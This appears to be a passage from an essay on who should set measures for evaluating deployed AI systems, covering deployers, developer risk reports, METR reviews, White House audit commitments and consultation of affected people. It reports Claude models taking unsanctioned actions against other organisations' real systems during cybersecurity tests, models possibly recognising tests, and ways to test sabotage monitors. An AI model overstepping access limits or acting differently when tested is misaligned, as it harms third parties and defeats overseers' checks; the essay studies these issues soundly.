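One objection is that companies already measure their deployed systems, by recording how people use them and comparing different versions. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, speed and completed tasks show whether a system meets the deployer's goals, but not whether users can check an answer or how much work it takes to correct one. The reply is fair for those measures but doesn't apply to every deployer. At Penda Health, for example, researchers checked the tool's alerts against physicians' ratings. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept a stronger form of the objection, that researchers should standardise what good practitioners already do.

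Comparing scores is a harder problem, as it is when every hospital writes its own test. One answer is to test several models with the same fixed set-up, which makes the scores comparable but means the test matches any particular clinic less closely.

### Harms a bank would never see

Deployers are much less useful for judging harms that are very rare or that happen to somebody else. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one incident per 47,000. If a bank's chatbot caused some harm that rarely, the bank would have about a 2% chance of seeing it in 1,000 test conversations.

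Even Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Few deployers could search that many transcripts, and because the victims weren't Anthropic's customers, a deployer might also have had little reason to look.

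A harm that is rare in ordinary use can be common under particular conditions. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

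A hospital could reasonably say that this 21% doesn't apply to its appointment chatbot, since both *S* and *C* are different. A government can't dismiss the result so easily, because it has to consider what happens if the safeguards fail or someone removes them. Deployers could still make such tests more realistic. They know which systems they let AI agents control, how often staff approve an agent's actions without reading them, and how long it takes to shut an agent down.

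### What METR found missing

Governments, company boards and deployers mostly have to rely on evidence that developers collect about themselves. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what a specialist reader thinks of such evidence.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied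 less on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

As with Mansouri and Arai's benchmarks, evidence can't settle whether to release a model if it would look the same whether the model was safe or dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of this difficulty, listing among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A conclusion that rests on models' limited capabilities also needs rechecking whenever the models improve.

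The reviewers read a fuller version of the report than the public one. Some of the withheld examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a bank or government agency reading only the public version could have trusted that monitoring too much.

METR's complaints about an earlier report were more specific. Anthropic had argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used them. In May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

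By November, METR's disagreement with Anthropic was about a threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). If two well-informed groups can disagree, on much the same evidence, about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold needs a more exact definition before it can trigger a decision. Project Hyperion had a similar problem with "peak streamflow".

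Anthropic could also control what METR published. It had the right to veto the October review but made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose this and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much is missing but can't check it.

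A government evaluator isn't necessarily more open. In a two-day ARIA red-teaming exercise in October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. Political pressure reportedly kept the results from publication, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

### Auditors by 31 December

The US government now has a practical need for agreed measures. In December 2026 the White House published a timetable that it had settled with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

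| By the end of | Each company will |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

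The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are in place. Because the standards are internal, six companies could each adopt different ones, and passing an audit at one company might mean something quite different from passing at another.

Suppose a standard requires a company to monitor its AI agents for sabotage. An auditor can easily confirm that a monitor exists. To find out whether it works, the auditor could hide 100 simulated sabotage attempts among a month of normal activity and count how many the monitor flags within a day. The auditor would also have to count false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would catch all 100. Government officials would need to say in advance which result would make them object to a release. Otherwise, as with the product team's "groundedness"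 score, nobody would have a plan for acting on the result.

Deployers could contribute to some of these standards. For example, a bank can say how soon it needs to hear about a security incident, but it can't say how many sabotage attempts a developer's monitor should be allowed to miss.

### Who pays for a false alarm?

Deployers have a conflict of interest even when they know their setting well. They may prefer tests that their product will pass, just as developers like scores they can advertise. Singapore's rule that an outside firm must do the testing makes it harder to tamper with the results, but it doesn't stop a deployer from steering the tester towards risks the product is likely to handle well.

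A deployer can also choose badly for other people without rigging anything. In an invented example, a bank compares two AI tools that freeze accounts for suspected fraud. Each fraud caught saves the bank $1,000. Each wrongful freeze costs the bank $20 in staff time and costs the customer $180, perhaps in late fees on rent.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 95 | 80 |
| Wrongful freezes | 600 | 100 |
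| Gain to the bank | $83,000 | $78,000 |
| Gain after subtracting customers' losses | −$25,000 | $60,000 |

The bank would choose Tool A, although the bank and its customers together would be better off with no tool. The same conflict affects the threshold for freezing an account. Counting only its own costs, the bank should freeze any account with more than about a 2% chance of fraud (20 ÷ 1,020). If it also counts its customers' costs, the threshold rises to about 17% (200 ÷ 1,200). More test data wouldn't resolve this conflict, because the two thresholds differ only in whose losses they include.

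### Asking the people affected

The simplest argument for including affected people is that they bear the harm and have no other say in the decision. They also know things that a deployer's records leave out. For example, if a customer can't get through to complain about a frozen account and moves to another bank, the records may show only a closed account. The New York workshops on "erasure" showed that members of the public can spot such gaps without technical training.

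Consultation can also be used to justify decisions already made, as the commentary on the "dark side" of co-production warned. Even the Met Office's long-running user panel didn't lead to a product that many users had asked for. A bank could buy Tool A, hold a workshop with a few friendly customers and describe the tool as designed with the community. This might be worse than no consultation, because it would make the choice look fairer than it was.

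When a panel meets and what powers it has probably matter more than how often it meets. Customers could meet before the bank chooses a tool, decide which harms the test must count, and set a maximum rate of wrongful freezes. Specialists would still design the measurements. If the bank bought a tool that exceeded the limit, it would have to explain why in public, and the panel could publish its disagreement. This would restrict the bank somewhat, so few banks are likely to agree to it unless a regulator or a large customer insists.

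Affected people also disagree with one another. Someone who lost their savings to fraud may want the bank to freeze accounts at the slightest suspicion, while someone who missed rent because of a wrongful freeze may want it to wait for strong evidence. A panel recruited from only one of these groups would set a threshold that harms the other.

Releasing a powerful model could affect almost everyone, most of whom will never use it, and no workshop can represent them all. Elected governments have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable on their behalf, but to do so they need measures that the companies haven't chosen alone.
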